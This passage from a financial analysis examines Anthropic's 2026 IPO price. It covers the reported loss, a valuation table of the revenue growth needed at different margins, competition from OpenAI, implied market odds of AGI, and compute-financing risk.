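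That same day the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both fell by more than 2%. US indexes reached seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Chipmakers and cloud companies had been falling for weeks because investors worried about high valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure, and because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had suddenly left. Investors may still have believed in AI but doubted that the companies building the data centers would earn enough from them. However, a single day's trading in a heavily promoted new share is weak evidence for this. Armina Rosenberg of the fund manager Minotaur Capital, which was waiting for Anthropic shares, said that one listing "won't settle the debate".

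Anthropic's reported loss doesn't help in judging its IPO price. In *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Oreskovic (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and attributes most of the loss to the accounting for notes that convert into shares. Such notes become more expensive to honor when a company's value rises, so a loss like this can be a sign of success.

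To justify its listing price, Anthropic would need to be worth $2.6 trillion and make a yearly profit of about $106 billion by late 2031. This assumes that shareholders want a return of 12% a year, Anthropic pays no dividends, and the market then values it at 25 times its yearly profit. How fast its revenue must grow depends on its profit margin. The table starts from October's run rate of $81 billion and gives revenue in billions of dollars.

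| Profit margin in 2031 | Revenue needed at $83 a share | Growth per year | Revenue needed at $97.17 a share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,057 | 67% | 1,234 | 72% |
| 25% | 423 | 39% | 493 | 44% |
| 35% | 302 | 30% | 352 | 34% |

In the middle row, Anthropic would need about four-fifths of Alphabet's current revenue. It would reach that if its revenue doubled in each of the next two years and then grew 9% a year. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Issuing new stock to employees would slightly raise the revenue it needs. Reaching that revenue doesn't require AGI. OpenAI, which has a target date for an automated researcher, forecasts a similar $350 billion for itself in 2030. In the top row, where competition keeps margins at 10%, Anthropic would need more than $1 trillion of revenue, which is hard to imagine from today's kind of software.

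Competition is a risk for Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense-management company Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to use Anthropic's models less. But Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025.

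The price also limits how much investors can expect from AGI. Suppose Anthropic would have $1 trillion of revenue in 2031, at a 25% margin, with a country of geniuses. Under the same assumptions, the company would be worth $6.25 trillion that year, or about $3.5 trillion today. If it would be worth $750 billion without the geniuses, a price of $1.5 trillion implies that investors see about a 27% chance of that outcome. If it would be worth $1.2 trillion without them, the chance is 13%. Both are well below Amodei's even odds of the technology arriving by early 2029. But investors could agree with him about the technology and still expect competitors, governments or customers to take most of the gain.

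At least one large investor explains its stake without giving a date for AGI. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, said that most of the value would go to whoever is at the frontier, and that Anthropic had arguably the best chance of staying there. An investor could hold that view whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

Investors' doubts can also affect what the labs can build. Anthropic warned in its filing that its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips, and that if financing became scarcer or more expensive, contracted capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". If lenders to the cloud companies lose confidence, Anthropic could have less compute in 2028 than it has ordered, whatever Amodei expects by then.
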